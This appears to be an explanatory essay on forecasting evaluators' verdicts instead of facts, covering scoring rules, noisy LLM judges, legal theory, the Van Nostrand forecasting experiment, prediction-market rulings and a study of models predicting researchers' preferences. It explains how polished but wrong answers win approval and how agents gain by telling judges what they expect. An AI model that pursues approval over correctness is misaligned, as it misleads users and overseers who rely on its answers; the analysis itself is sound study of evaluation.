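# Forecasting Judgments Instead of Facts: When Predicting Approval Differs from Predicting Quality

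## What changes when a forecast is scored on a verdict

Suppose a student has answered a physics problem and a reviewer is about to read the answer. A forecaster could estimate the probability that the answer is correct or the probability that the reviewer will approve it. The two probabilities will be close if the reviewer is careful and the problem is easy. They can differ in other cases because approval depends not only on the physics but also on how much time the reviewer has, what they know, and whether a tidy layout makes them trust a bad step.

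Most familiar forecasts are about facts, such as whether it will rain. But much forecasting is about what somebody will say. Lawyers tell clients how a court is likely to rule. Some markets pay traders for matching other traders. AI companies train models to predict which of two replies a human rater will prefer, and popular rankings of AI systems are based on votes.

A *verdict* is the approval, rating, vote or ruling that an *evaluator* gives an item. The evaluator may be a person, a panel, a crowd or a model. *Quality* is the property the verdict is meant to track, such as correctness, accuracy or usefulness. *Resolution* means settling a forecasting question and determining who gets paid. The *approval gap* is the difference between ranking or choosing items by their actual or predicted verdicts and ranking or choosing them by quality.

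### Why an honest forecaster reports the chance of the verdict

Forecasting tournaments usually use a *proper scoring rule*, under which a forecaster expects to do best by reporting their true probability. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call the rule strictly proper when no other report does equally well. The idea came from meteorology. According to Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, Brier was the first to look for a score that forecasters couldn't expect to improve by reporting dishonestly, in 1950. He chose the squared error. If the forecaster reports probability p, the penalty is (p − y)², where y is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't. Among forecasting sites, Good Judgment Open uses this score and Metaculus uses a logarithmic one.

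A little algebra shows why the Brier score works. Say the forecaster privately believes the event has chance a. Their expected penalty for reporting p is

a(1 − p)² + (1 − a)p² = (p − a)² + a(1 − a).

The forecaster cannot control the last term. The term before it is zero when p equals a and positive otherwise, so the forecaster does best by reporting honestly.

The derivation does not depend on what the event is, since y stands for whatever the organizer records at resolution. If the organizer records whether the reviewer approved, then a is the chance of approval, and the best report is a. A forecaster who is certain that the answer is wrong and that the reviewer will miss the error should therefore report a probability near 1. This report is honest because it accurately answers the question about the reviewer.

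Using a different proper scoring rule doesn't help either. Under any proper rule, nobody can expect to beat a forecaster who knows the true probability of y, and here y is still the approval. The choice of rule does matter for some purposes, because, as Waghmare and Ziegel point out, proper rules can rank two imperfect forecasters differently.

Meteorologists and engineers face a version of this problem when they check forecasts against imperfect instruments. *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) explains that a scoring rule applied to noisy readings will generally favor more spread-out forecasts than the same rule applied to the true values. To score well, a forecaster has to predict the thermometer's reading, including its error. A reviewer is a worse case than a thermometer because a reviewer's errors can depend on how an answer looks.

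### The approval identity

To see how far the two questions come apart, let q be the chance that an item is correct. Let t be the chance that the evaluator approves it if it is correct, and f the chance that the evaluator approves it if it is wrong. An item can win approval in two ways. It can be correct and get approval, which has probability q·t, or it can be wrong and get approval anyway, which has probability (1 − q)·f. Both cannot happen at once, so the probabilities add:

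P(approve) = q·t + (1 − q)·f.

Statisticians have long used this relation for medical tests, where t is called sensitivity and 1 − f is called specificity. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) calls it the classical misclassification relationship and applies it to LLM judges, language models that judge outputs in place of a person.

The formula can be rearranged as f + q·(t − f). If t and f are the same for every item, and t is larger than f, approval rises linearly with q, so ranking items by their chance of approval also ranks them by their chance of being correct. *Noise tolerance of learning to rank under class-conditional label noise* (2022) makes the same point for machine learning. When error rates are constant, the best possible predictor of the noisy labels also gives the best ranking on the true ones. A forecaster who can only predict this reviewer's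 verdicts would therefore still rank the answers correctly.

Even so, the probabilities themselves are off. If t = 0.9 and f = 0.3, an answer that is certainly wrong has a 30% chance of approval and one that is certainly right has a 90% chance, so the whole range from 0 to 1 is compressed between those two figures. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses the same error rates to show that the raw pass rate overstates a model's accuracy when the true accuracy is below 75% and understates it when the true accuracy is above 75%. This distortion doesn't affect which answer is judged better, but it matters when deciding whether an answer is good enough to act on.

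The ranking itself can fail once f differs from item to item. Presentation is the obvious reason it would. A wrong answer in confident, well-organized prose is harder to catch than a wrong answer with its bad step in plain view. Compare two answers, with numbers made up for illustration:

| | Chance correct (q) | Approval if correct (t) | Approval if wrong (f) | Chance of approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
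| Plain answer | 0.7 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.63 + 0.09 = 0.72 |
| Polished answer | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.45 + 0.40 = 0.85 |

The reviewer approves the plain answer 72% of the time and the polished one 85%, although the polished answer is right no more than half the time. Someone who chooses the answer with the higher predicted approval will therefore get the one that is right less often.

With everything else fixed, the order flips once f, the share of wrong polished answers that the reviewer approves, exceeds 54%. At an f of 80%, the plain answer would need a 92% chance of being correct to match the polished coin flip's approval rate. Even a polished answer known to be wrong would be approved 80% of the time, more often than the plain one.

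When forecasts are scored on the reviewer's verdict, a proper scoring rule rewards forecasters for learning what the reviewer approves. Someone who understands the physics perfectly and reports 0.5 for the polished answer has an expected Brier penalty of 0.25, while someone who reports 0.85 has an expected penalty of about 0.13. On the plain answer, the two would report 0.70 and 0.72, so their expected penalties would be almost the same. A tournament made up mostly of plain answers would therefore give little sign of which forecasters were predicting correctness and which were predicting the reviewer's verdict.

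Error rates can vary between items without changing the ranking. *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) derives the identity with a separate t and f for every item. It assumes that t always exceeds f, since a verdict is uninformative when the two are equal and misleading when t is lower. It then gives conditions under which ranking by the noisy label still matches ranking by the true probability, which are roughly as follows. First, the evaluator's error rates may depend on the item only through a score that sorts items the way q does. Second, errors must be most common on items with q near one half, which is plausible for human reviewers because people make more mistakes on hard items. Third, the rate of wrong rejections minus the rate of wrong approvals must not rise as q rises. The plain and polished answers break this third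 condition because the difference is −0.7 for the polished answer and −0.2 for the plain one. The reviewer is more lenient toward errors in the polished answer, which is also more likely to contain one.

Menon and colleagues also show that an answer has a better-than-even chance of approval exactly when it has a better-than-even chance of being correct, provided the reviewer errs equally often in both directions on any given item and always less than half the time. This holds even if the error rate varies between items, but the ranking can still be wrong. An answer with q = 0.9 that the reviewer misjudges 40% of the time wins approval 58% of the time, while one with q = 0.7 that the reviewer never misjudges wins it 70% of the time. For any cutoff other than one half, even a yes-or-no decision requires knowing the error rate on that item. The result doesn't apply to a reviewer who is swayed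 by polish, because that reviewer's errors aren't symmetric.

### Paying for the truth through a noisy verdict

An organizer who knows t and f can repair the incentive so that forecasters do best by reporting q honestly. The simplest repair follows from a result in *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation*. The organizer asks for q, the chance that the answer is correct, uses the identity to convert it into a chance of approval, and scores the result against the verdict. A forecaster who thinks the plain answer has a 70% chance of being right can report 0.7, because the organizer will convert it to 0.72 before scoring it.

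Liu and Chen (2018), in *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, adjust the payment instead. Write S(p, 1) for the score that forecast p would earn if the answer were known to be correct, and S(p, 0) for the score if it were known to be wrong. The organizer pays

- [(1 − f)·S(p, 1) − (1 − t)·S(p, 0)] / (t − f) when the evaluator approves,
- [t·S(p, 0) − f·S(p, 1)] / (t − f) when the evaluator rejects.

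Averaged over the evaluator's errors, these scores equal S(p, 1) for a correct answer and S(p, 0) for a wrong one. The forecaster's expected score is therefore the same as if someone had checked the answer against the truth. This also lets the organizer compare forecasters by accuracy without observing the correct answers.

Both repairs depend on the size of t − f. When it is zero, the evaluator approves right and wrong answers equally often, and no payment scheme can extract information from the verdicts. When it is small, the verdicts carry a little information and a lot of noise. Under the payments of Liu and Chen, the variance of a forecaster's score grows with 1/(t − f)², which is 36 times as large for the polished answer as for the plain one. Under the conversion method, the incentives become weak. A forecaster who reports 0 for the polished answer, where the true figure is 0.5, expects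 a Brier score only 0.0025 worse than an accurate report would earn. If the organizer scored the forecast on the truth, the same mistake would worsen the expected score by 0.25.

The other weak point is that somebody has to know t and f for the item in question. People who evaluate AI models face this problem when they estimate what share of a model's answers are correct. They can solve the identity for q, giving q = (P(approve) − f) / (t − f), a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. They estimate t and f on a calibration set, a batch of answers whose correctness someone has checked. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one calibration set for two models that the judge treats differently. Suppose each of the two answers above is typical of a model's output, and the evaluator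 measures f = 0.3 on plain answers and applies it to both models. The estimate for the plain model is 70% correct, which is right. The estimate for the polished model is 92%, when the truth is 50%. The correction has made the comparison worse, widening the polished model's lead from 13 points to 22, because dividing by t − f magnifies any error in f.

Measuring f separately on polished answers fixes the bias but requires more checked answers. Even then, a two-point error in the polished model's observed approval rate would move the estimate by 20 points.

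### Three relations between a verdict and a fact

The discussion so far assumes that an item is correct or incorrect regardless of what the reviewer thinks. That is true of a physics problem but not of some other questions, and the size of the approval gap depends on how the verdict relates to the fact.

Sometimes the verdict determines the fact being forecast. If the question is which of five songs will get the most votes, the voters can't be wrong about the answer, because their votes determine it. In the identity, t is 1 and f is 0, so the chance of approval equals q. The same goes for whether a court will order a company to pay. Once no appeal remains, the order stands even if it is unjust.

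More often the verdict is evidence of a fact. The reviewer's approval is evidence that the physics is right, and an expert panel's rating of a medical answer is evidence that the advice is sound. In these cases t and f describe how accurately the reviewer or panel judges the fact, and someone with an answer key can measure them.

The remaining case is harder because there may be no answer key, as when a critic judges whether a film is good or a panel judges how much value a charity has created. Most people would still not say that the critic's first reaction settles the question, since the critic may have been tired or missed something in the second half. It is natural to treat the verdict as a stand-in for what the evaluator would say after full reflection, with enough time and all the relevant information. The identity still applies if q is the chance that this considered verdict would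 be favorable, and t and f are the rates at which the hasty verdict is favorable when the considered one would or would not be. Nobody observes the considered verdict, so the closest substitute is to give the evaluator more time and evidence and see whether they change their mind. If the same critic gives different answers in March and in June having learned nothing new, at least one of those answers was not the considered one. People do regard their own earlier ratings as mistakes and revise them for reasons, which seems to count against the view that there is no fact about what a person would conclude under ideal conditions, only what they conclude on each occasion. If that view were right, the verdict would make the fact here too, and there would be no gap between predicting the verdict and predicting the fact.

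A verdict can stand in more than one of these relations at once. *Final But Not Infallible* (1998) discusses the philosopher John Searle's example of an umpire who calls a player out. The umpire is reporting what happened on the field, but the call also puts the player out. The legal theorist Ruiter saw that this has an awkward consequence for criminal trials. If a judge's declaration makes it the case that X is guilty, then a judge who convicts an innocent person has apparently spoken the truth. *Final But Not Infallible* answers by separating two conversations. In the one between the prosecution and the defense, the ruling settles the dispute, and X now counts as guilty in law. The other is between the judge and anyone who questions the ruling, and there "X is guilty" is a claim that the judge has to defend and that may be false.

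The wording of a question determines whether there is a gap between its subject and the verdict that resolves it. There is no gap in "Will the court convict X?", but there is one in "Did X do it?" when the conviction resolves it. In both cases, the forecaster's best report is the probability of conviction.

### Holmes and Hart on whether law is a prediction

Legal theorists have long argued over whether the first of these relations might be the only one. In *The Path of the Law* (1897), Oliver Wendell Holmes said that the object of legal study is prediction. Judges command the force of the state, people want to know when it will be used against them, and lawyers exist to tell them. By "the law" Holmes meant "the prophecies of what the courts will do in fact" and nothing grander. To see the subject clearly, he advised looking at it as a bad man would, who cares whether he will have to pay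 and not about legal axioms or right and wrong. To him, a duty to keep a contract amounts to a prediction that he will owe damages if he breaks it.

If Holmes is right, a lawyer who predicts courts perfectly has nothing more to learn about the law. Quality and verdict would be the same thing, so an approval gap would be impossible by definition. Holmes gives the example of a client who wore a white hat when he made a contract. The lawyer leaves out the hat because it won't affect what the courts do. But if judges did favor men in white hats, Holmes's definition, taken strictly, would make the hat part of the law. Most people would say instead that the judges were getting the law wrong, and the same reasoning applies to the polished answer.

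The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the classic reply in *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He imagined a game without an official scorer, in which the players keep score by applying the scoring rule and mostly agree. He then added a scorer whose rulings are final. In one sense the score is now whatever the scorer says it is, since nothing a player says can change the result. But the scorer's job is still to apply the scoring rule. A scorer who is drunk or honestly mistaken may record a run when the batsman never moved. The run counts even though the ruling was wrong, so in Hart's terms the ruling is final but not infallible.

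Hart then describes another game, "scorer's discretion," whose only scoring rule is that the score is whatever the scorer chooses to say. A player of that game who announced a score could only be predicting the scorer, and nobody could sensibly ask whether the scorer had made a mistake. Holmes's account fits that game, but Hart objects that it misdescribes cricket and, for the same reason, law. In an ordinary game, a player who calls out the score is applying the scoring rule unofficially. If the scorer disagrees, the player's statement no longer counts, but it would be odd to call it a failed forecast.

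The prediction theory is weakest when applied to judges. On Holmes's definition, a judge who wants to know what the law is would be trying to predict their own ruling, which doesn't help them decide how to rule. In an earlier chapter, *The Foundations of a Legal System*, Hart writes that the judge's statement that a rule is valid is "not a prophecy of but part of the reason for his decision." A trial judge can try to predict what an appeal court will do, but the highest court has no court above it whose rulings it could predict.

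Holmes has a partial defense. He was explaining what a client buys from a lawyer, and he said that he separated law from morals only to learn and understand the law. Hart allows that the prediction theory may have some truth when applied to statements by private people and their advisers. He also concedes something to it in hard cases, where it is unclear whether a general rule applies. A rule against vehicles in the park covers cars, but it may not be clear whether it covers roller skates or a child's electric toy car, so the court has to choose. He writes that often all anyone can usefully offer in such cases is "a guarded prediction of what the courts will do." Hart accepts that judges have this kind of discretion, as *Hart on Judicial Discretion* stresses, and denies only that it reduces all of law to scorer's discretion. So within one legal system, a ruling can be evidence about a settled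 rule in easy cases and can partly make the rule in hard ones.

Hart seems to be right about what law is, though Holmes is right about what a client with money at stake will pay to know. For a forecaster, Hart's most useful remark may be his comparison of predicting courts to predicting that a chess player will move the bishop diagonally. That prediction is very reliable, and it rests on knowing that chess players accept a rule about bishops. Similarly, someone who knows the rules of cricket can forecast a conscientious scorer almost perfectly without having studied the scorer. Someone else could do as well by watching the scorer for a season. The two forecasters will disagree only about the runs that the scorer gets wrong, and a tournament that resolves on the scorer's book favors the one who watched the scorer.

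## Predicting what a particular judge will decide

The simplest way to score forecasts of a verdict is to pick one evaluator who takes no part in the forecasting and ask forecasters what that person will conclude. Organizers usually do this because good judgment is scarce. In 2018 Ozzie Gooen, a programmer who later built the forecasting site Foretold, proposed *prediction-augmented evaluation*, a way to use one trusted evaluator for far more items than she could examine herself.

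Say a scientist rates papers from 1 to 10. Her colleagues trust her ratings, but she has time to rate only ten of the hundred papers waiting. Forecasters get a month to predict her rating of every paper, assigning a probability to each possible score. The organizer then draws ten papers at random for her to rate and pays the forecasters according to how well they predicted those ratings. For the other ninety papers, readers use the combined forecast in place of a rating.

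Forecasters don't know which papers the evaluator will read, so they have a reason to do their best on all of them. If each paper has a chance s of being judged, and the organizer pays a proper score only on judged papers, a forecaster's expected payment is s times what it would be if the evaluator judged everything. Multiplying by a constant doesn't change which report is best, so honest reporting stays optimal however small s gets. But if s falls from 10% to 1%, an hour of work on a paper earns a tenth as much unless the organizer makes each payment ten times larger, so the scheme saves the evaluator's time but not the prize money.

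The ten papers the evaluator judges have to be drawn at random. Gooen also considered letting her pick the papers whose forecasts look most doubtful, which would make better use of her time, but forecasters might then work only on the papers they expected her to pick. With a random draw, the organizer can also use her ten ratings to estimate how far the forecasts are from the ratings she would give the other ninety, but not how far her ratings are from the papers' real merit.

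The scheme can also narrow that second distance by giving the evaluator fewer papers to judge. She can then spend 40 hours on each instead of 4, so the forecasters predict something closer to her considered verdict. The economist Robin Hanson described a version with a longer wait in the same month. Traders would bet on how historians would rank a scientific paper thirty years later, if it were randomly selected for study. By then the historians would know whether later work had built on the paper, which no reviewer can know today.

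In *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel*, Gooen suggests that the evaluator need only learn about as much as the forecasters knew and check that they were well calibrated, meaning that things they call 70% likely happen 70% of the time. He imagines calibrated forecasters who share everything they find, so the evaluator starts with all of their evidence. Further research may raise or lower her estimate, but on average it will match theirs, since otherwise they could have predicted the change. From their point of view, the extra research only makes payments more variable.

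He adds that calibration can't be taken for granted, and this seems a bigger problem than he allows. Forecasters have a reason to be calibrated about the facts because the evaluator investigates independently. If they know that she will read only their comments, a forecaster who finds an awkward document has little reason to post it, and any mistake they all share will also appear in her verdict.

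### The Van Nostrand experiment

A team tried the scheme on Foretold and published the results in December 2019, in *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* and a companion post, *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*. The evaluator was Elizabeth Van Nostrand, an independent researcher known for "epistemic spot checks," blog posts in which she investigates a few of a book's claims to judge how far to trust it. She chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of industrialization in Western Europe. One was that British law before the Industrial Revolution suited industry better than Continental law did.

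For most claims, the judge gave a probability distribution, on a scale from 0% to 100%, for where her confidence in the claim would settle after ten more hours of research. She first made a three-minute guess for each claim. Forecasters then predicted the distribution she would give after about 45 minutes of work. The team paid them a base sum plus a bonus based on how much they beat the group's combined forecast.

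The nineteen people in the experienced pool came from a mailing list the team had built through effective altruism events and other forecasting sites. Some of them were about as good as the best tournament forecasters. After that run, the team decided to add a comparison group from Positly, a site where people do small online tasks for pay. These crowdworkers earned about $15 an hour, and the team did not tell them who the judge was.

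Van Nostrand spent six hours judging eight claims drawn at random from the ten. Before she started, the team gave her the sources and arguments from the forecasters' comments, with the probabilities and opinions removed. She saw the removed material after reaching her verdicts and didn't change any of the verdicts.

The team scored the forecasts with a version of the logarithmic rule, which gives a perfect forecast 0 and worse ones negative numbers. The experienced pool's average forecast scored about −0.5 per claim, roughly the score for giving 70% to an event that then happens. The crowdworkers' average forecast and Van Nostrand's own three-minute guesses both scored about −4, similar to the score for giving 5% to an event that happens.

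The difference is large, but some of it probably has little to do with economic history. A logarithmic score heavily penalizes a narrow distribution in the wrong place. Most of the experienced pool's improvement on her guesses came from the first two forecasts on each claim, and the team thought this might be because averaging even two or three distributions widens the result. They also noticed that mixing in a flat distribution, which treats every answer as equally likely, would have improved the predictions. So a forecaster who knew only that three-minute guesses tend to be overconfident could have made some of the same improvement.

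The sample was also small. The 95% confidence intervals around the two pools' scores overlapped for 80 to 90% of the run. In two earlier trials, with about a tenth of the effort, forecasters had predicted Van Nostrand poorly. The experiment suggests that a motivated group can predict a careful researcher's conclusions, which is what the team set out to learn, but it doesn't show how reliably.

A combined forecast from the experienced pool cost about 20% more than asking Van Nostrand directly, not counting the organizers' time. The team put the ratio of benefit to cost at 72 or 73%, which implies that the forecasts supplied about 87% as much information as her own research did. An organizer who could buy more of her hours would get better value by doing so. Forecasting makes sense if her hours run out or the forecasters become cheaper, and the team had not yet tried to cut costs.

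Forecasts with high average accuracy may still be of little use. *[Part 1]* gives the example of a venture capitalist whose forecasters always predict that she won't invest. They are right 99 times out of 100, but they are wrong about the one company that would have made the money.

All of these figures depend on treating Van Nostrand's verdict as the truth. To calculate how much information the forecasts supplied, the team assumed that she was unbiased and took the average of her final distribution as the correct answer. If she was wrong about British law, a forecaster who made the same mistake got full credit. The team tested her consistency. She spent three more hours on each of two claims, and a week later she reread her notes on the others and gave new verdicts. The team found her highly consistent, which is some evidence that her verdicts were close to her considered judgments, but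 not that a specialist in the period would agree with her.

The forecasters' comments are a separate problem. One forecaster had written that the claim about British law was probably true, because the English Civil War and the Glorious Revolution had curbed the monarchy and strengthened merchants. Van Nostrand's briefing left out "probably true" but kept the history, which itself supports the claim. People usually write down the evidence that led them to their forecast, so a judge who reads only that evidence will tend to move toward the forecast. The score may therefore partly measure how well the forecasters persuaded her. The team recognized this and proposed repeating the test on claims with known answers, without showing the evaluator any comments. That would also have measured the approval gap, which the original design could not do.

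### Paying people to agree with the boss

A reader who commented on *[Part 1]* pointed out another problem. Under this scheme, a forecaster who thinks the evaluator is systematically biased earns nothing by telling her and does best by predicting the biased verdict. A boss who read employees' research and paid for whatever seemed valuable could at least reward the warning.

The economist Canice Prendergast studied this incentive in *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993). In his model, a firm asks a worker to investigate something, such as how well a product will sell, but can't check the answer in time to base his pay on it. The manager also investigates, and pays the worker more the closer his report is to her finding. This gives him a reason to do the work, because two people who investigate the same thing tend to reach similar answers. But the worker often has some idea of what the manager thinks,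 and he can get closer to her finding by shifting his report toward what he thinks she believes.

A simplified version of the model shows how far he will lean. Let the worker's finding be w and the manager's be m, each equal to the truth plus an independent error with variance 1. The worker also hears a rumor, r, about the manager's finding, which equals m plus another independent error with variance 1. Nobody knows anything else about the truth. If the firm could pay for closeness to the truth, as measured by squared error, the worker would report

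(2/3)·w + (1/3)·r.

He gives the rumor some weight because the manager's finding is real evidence. When the firm pays for closeness to m instead, his best report is

(1/3)·w + (2/3)·r.

The weights have swapped. If he heard the manager's finding perfectly, he would repeat it to her and she would learn nothing. If he heard no rumor, he would report his own finding.

The manager can't fully undo the shading, even if she knows he does it, because she doesn't know exactly what he heard. She can subtract her own finding and scale up the rest, but this gives her w plus twice the error in the rumor, a reading with variance 5 instead of 1. Adding it to her own finding cuts the variance of her estimate from 1 to 0.83. A plain report of w would have cut it to 0.5, so the shading destroys two thirds of the value of his investigation.

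Prendergast concluded that a firm has to trade off effort against honesty. A worker on a flat wage has no reason to distort his report, but he also has no reason to investigate. If honest reports matter enough, a firm may do better without incentive pay.

The team in the Van Nostrand experiment asked forecasters to predict her verdict, so trying to match her judgment wasn't dishonest. Her published spot checks showed how she weighs evidence, and the experienced forecasters knew she was the judge, while the crowdworkers did not. The experiment's design can't show whether the experienced forecasters did better because they knew more history, because they were better at forecasting and worked harder, or because they knew more about her.

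*[Part 1]* suggests asking each forecaster for two numbers, a prediction of Van Nostrand's verdict and their own belief about the claim. A person who predicts her accurately and still disagrees with her seems to understand her reasoning and reject it, so their disagreement deserves attention. This is a good idea, and it would have given the forecaster who noticed a bias a place to record it. But only the first number earns money, so forecasters are paid the same even if their second number is careless or insincere.

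### When a market settles on a ruling

A prediction market pays according to somebody's ruling on whether an event happened. A "Yes" share pays $1 if the ruling is that it did and nothing otherwise, but people read a price of 30 cents as a 30% chance of the event itself.

In 2025 Polymarket, a large prediction market that runs on cryptocurrency, let traders bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He had worn military-style clothes in public since Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022. Under the rules, the answer would be yes if he was photographed or filmed in a suit, as judged by a consensus of credible reporting. On June 24 he arrived at a NATO summit in The Hague wearing a dark jacket with matching trousers and no tie. Several news outlets called it a suit, but many traders insisted it wasn't.

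Polymarket sent such disputes to UMA, a separate system in which holders of a digital token act as a jury. First, someone proposes an answer and posts a bond. If nobody objects within a short window, the answer stands. An objector must also post a bond, and repeated objections send the question to a vote. Token holders vote in secret and reveal their votes later, and each vote is weighted by the tokens the voter has staked. Voters on the winning side earn a reward, while the others lose a little of their stake.

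The suit question went through these steps, and in early July the token holders ruled "No." By then, people had traded more than $200 million on it. Anyone still holding "Yes" shares got nothing, including people who had bought them after seeing the photographs.

It is hard to say that the voters were plainly wrong, because whether that outfit was a suit is about as unclear as whether Hart's toy car is a vehicle. But it made no difference to a trader whether the ruling would be right. Once June was over, no new photograph could change the answer, and the only thing left to forecast was the vote. A trader who was 90% sure that the outfit was a suit, but thought the voters had only a 20% chance of agreeing, should have sold "Yes" shares at any price above 20 cents.

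The same reasoning applies less strongly to every market. Apart from the effects of fees, interest and traders' dislike of risk, the fair price of a "Yes" share is the chance of a "Yes" ruling. The approval identity gives that chance, where q is the chance that the event happens, t is the chance of a "Yes" ruling if it happens, and f is the chance of a "Yes" ruling if it doesn't.

Error rates are low for ordinary questions. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to resolve 1,499 forecasting questions. An expert forecaster carefully checked 100 of the results and found four errors. One "Yes" should have been "No," one "No" should have been "Yes," and the agents had answered two questions they should have annulled. Since about 30% of the questions resolved "Yes," these counts suggest a t of about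 0.97 and an f of about 0.015, though one error in each direction is very little evidence.

If a market's rulings were about that accurate, an event with an even chance of happening would trade at 49 cents, close to its true probability. An event with a 1% chance would trade at about 2.5 cents, and most of that price would reflect the chance of a mistaken ruling. Someone who read the price as a probability would think the event two and a half times as likely as it was. Prices near zero or one therefore need the most caution, because a mistaken ruling can be more likely than the unexpected outcome itself.

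Annulled questions distort prices too. According to Bosse and colleagues, Metaculus has annulled about 8% of its questions. If a market had the same rate and paid both sides 50 cents when it couldn't settle a question, an event that was certain to happen would trade at 96 cents, even if every other ruling were correct. Careful wording prevents only some annulments. In the checked sample, one question had to be annulled because a US government shutdown had stopped the data from being collected.

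### Predicting experts' choices between research proposals

Van Nostrand and the token holders judged questions about the past. Evaluators also judge work that nobody has done yet, and AI companies would like models to predict those judgments. If a model could tell which research proposals experienced researchers would prefer, it could screen far more proposals than they have time to read. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested how well current models predict these preferences for AI safety research.

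Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 prompts. Ten researchers with between six months and four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four researchers scoring each one. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The schedule allowed about ten minutes per proposal, including the discussion.

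The first scores were close to useless as a standard. One researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of researchers from the other discussion pair 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%. Discussion alone didn't improve agreement, which rose to 68% only for preferences that a researcher still held with strong confidence afterward. Baig and colleagues kept these preferences, required a gap of at least two points between the two proposals' scores, and limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs of proposals, each labeled with one researcher's choice.

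They estimate that other researchers match these labels 77% of the time. Often no other researcher had scored both proposals, so they took a score for each proposal from researchers outside the original discussion and compared the two scores. On the 50 pairs where one other researcher had scored both, agreement was 83%. The best of the nineteen models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the weakest matched 41%.

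Even 60% may overstate the models' ability. If nineteen people flipped coins on 92 pairs, the best would be expected to score about 60% and the worst about 40%, almost exactly the range that the models covered. Some results suggest that Fable 5 was doing more than guessing. Its score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning. When it could see the prompts, it scored 69% on pairs whose proposals answered different prompts, but only 31% on the 18 pairs that shared a prompt. Baig and colleagues attribute the 31% to models choosing the proposal that better answered the prompt, although both the models and the researchers had been instructed not to focus on that. With the prompt hidden, five leading models improved by an average of 17 points on these pairs.

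Newer models did not reliably do better in Baig and colleagues' tests. Fable 5 came out in June 2026, and the runner-up, Moonshot's Kimi K3, came out in July and matched 59% of the labels. But three versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI also released in July each matched 48%, while Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, matched 56%.

TASTE also directly compares predicting a verdict with judging quality. In the standard test, Baig and colleagues told the model about the researchers and asked which proposal a particular researcher had scored higher. In another version, they asked the model to use its own judgment. Neither version worked consistently better. Fable 5 scored 60% on both, while Claude Opus 5 rose from 51% to 62% when asked for its own judgment. The models seem to have known too little about the researchers for the choice of question to matter.

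When given examples of earlier scores, some models tried to learn how individual researchers scored. One reasoned that a researcher identified as R1 tended to give 3s and marked down ideas that relied heavily on synthetic data. Baig and colleagues call this overfitting, because it isn't what they mean by research taste. But it is a sensible way to predict R1's scores, and R1 supplied 38 of the 92 labels.

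It would be a mistake to treat 77% as the ceiling, because it measures how often one fallible judge agrees with another. Suppose that every pair does contain a better proposal, and that the labeling researcher and the checking researcher each pick it with probability r, making their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

r² + (1 − r)² = 0.77,

which makes r about 0.87. A model that always knew the better proposal would then match 87% of the labels. The figure would be higher if the labels were more reliable than the checks, which is plausible because Baig and colleagues filtered the labels for confidence and not the checks. If the checking researchers were right 80% of the time, for example, the labels would have to be right 95% of the time to produce the same agreement.

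The same calculation gives an r of about 0.62 for the researchers' first scores, which agreed 53% of the time. A perfect judge of proposals would have matched only 62% of those preferences and would have looked barely better than chance. A model that had learned each researcher's habits could have scored higher, up to the rate at which that researcher would make the same choice again.

Baig and colleagues recorded the researchers' discussions and sorted the causes of disagreement. In 17% of cases one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9% one didn't know about earlier work. More time and better information would fix those. Another 23% came from different expectations about facts, such as how well a technique would generalize, which experiments could in principle settle. But in 21% of cases the researchers weighted importance, tractability and novelty differently. The calculation above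 assumes that one proposal in each pair is better, and for these pairs that may not be true until someone decides whose weights to use.

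## Beauty contests: forecasters who are paid for matching each other

Elizabeth Van Nostrand did her own research and reached her own verdicts, and the forecasters who predicted them could influence her only through the evidence they posted. A *beauty contest* is a game with no separate judge, which pays players for matching what the other players choose. The players' combined answers are the verdict, and each player earns money by getting close to it.

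The term "beauty contest" comes from the economist John Maynard Keynes. In chapter 12 of *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), he compared professional investing to newspaper competitions in which readers picked the six prettiest faces from a hundred photographs. The prize went to the reader whose picks came closest to the average preferences of all entrants.

A naive reader picks the faces they find prettiest, while a reader who wants the prize picks the faces they think most people find prettiest. But the other readers want the prize too, so their entries may not reflect their own tastes either. Keynes called trying to predict "what average opinion expects the average opinion to be" the third degree, and he believed that some people went on to the fourth, fifth and higher degrees.

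The higher degrees matter because people's beliefs about what others prefer can differ from what those others actually prefer. If every reader privately prefers face A but believes that everyone else will enter face B, they all enter B, so B wins and every prediction is correct. The verdict in a beauty contest therefore need not depend on the faces at all, whereas an outside judge may be wrong about the faces but has at least looked at them.

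### Kittens and the size of a majority

Planet Money, an economics podcast from the American broadcaster NPR, ran a version of the contest with about 12,000 people, who watched videos of a kitten, a slow loris and a baby polar bear. The podcast randomly assigned people to pick either the animal they found cutest or the one they thought other participants were most likely to vote cutest (*Our Cute Animal Experiment, Explained*, 2011).

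| | Kitten | Loris | Polar bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own favorite | 50% | 27% | 23% |
| Predicted favorite | 75.7% | 14.7% | 9.6% |

Since the groups were random, about half of the second group presumably liked the kitten best. At least a quarter of the group must then have picked it over their own favorite. NPR's *Ranking Cute Animals* (2011) gives the example of Marla Wood, a Colorado listener who preferred the loris but chose the kitten because she thought everybody else would.

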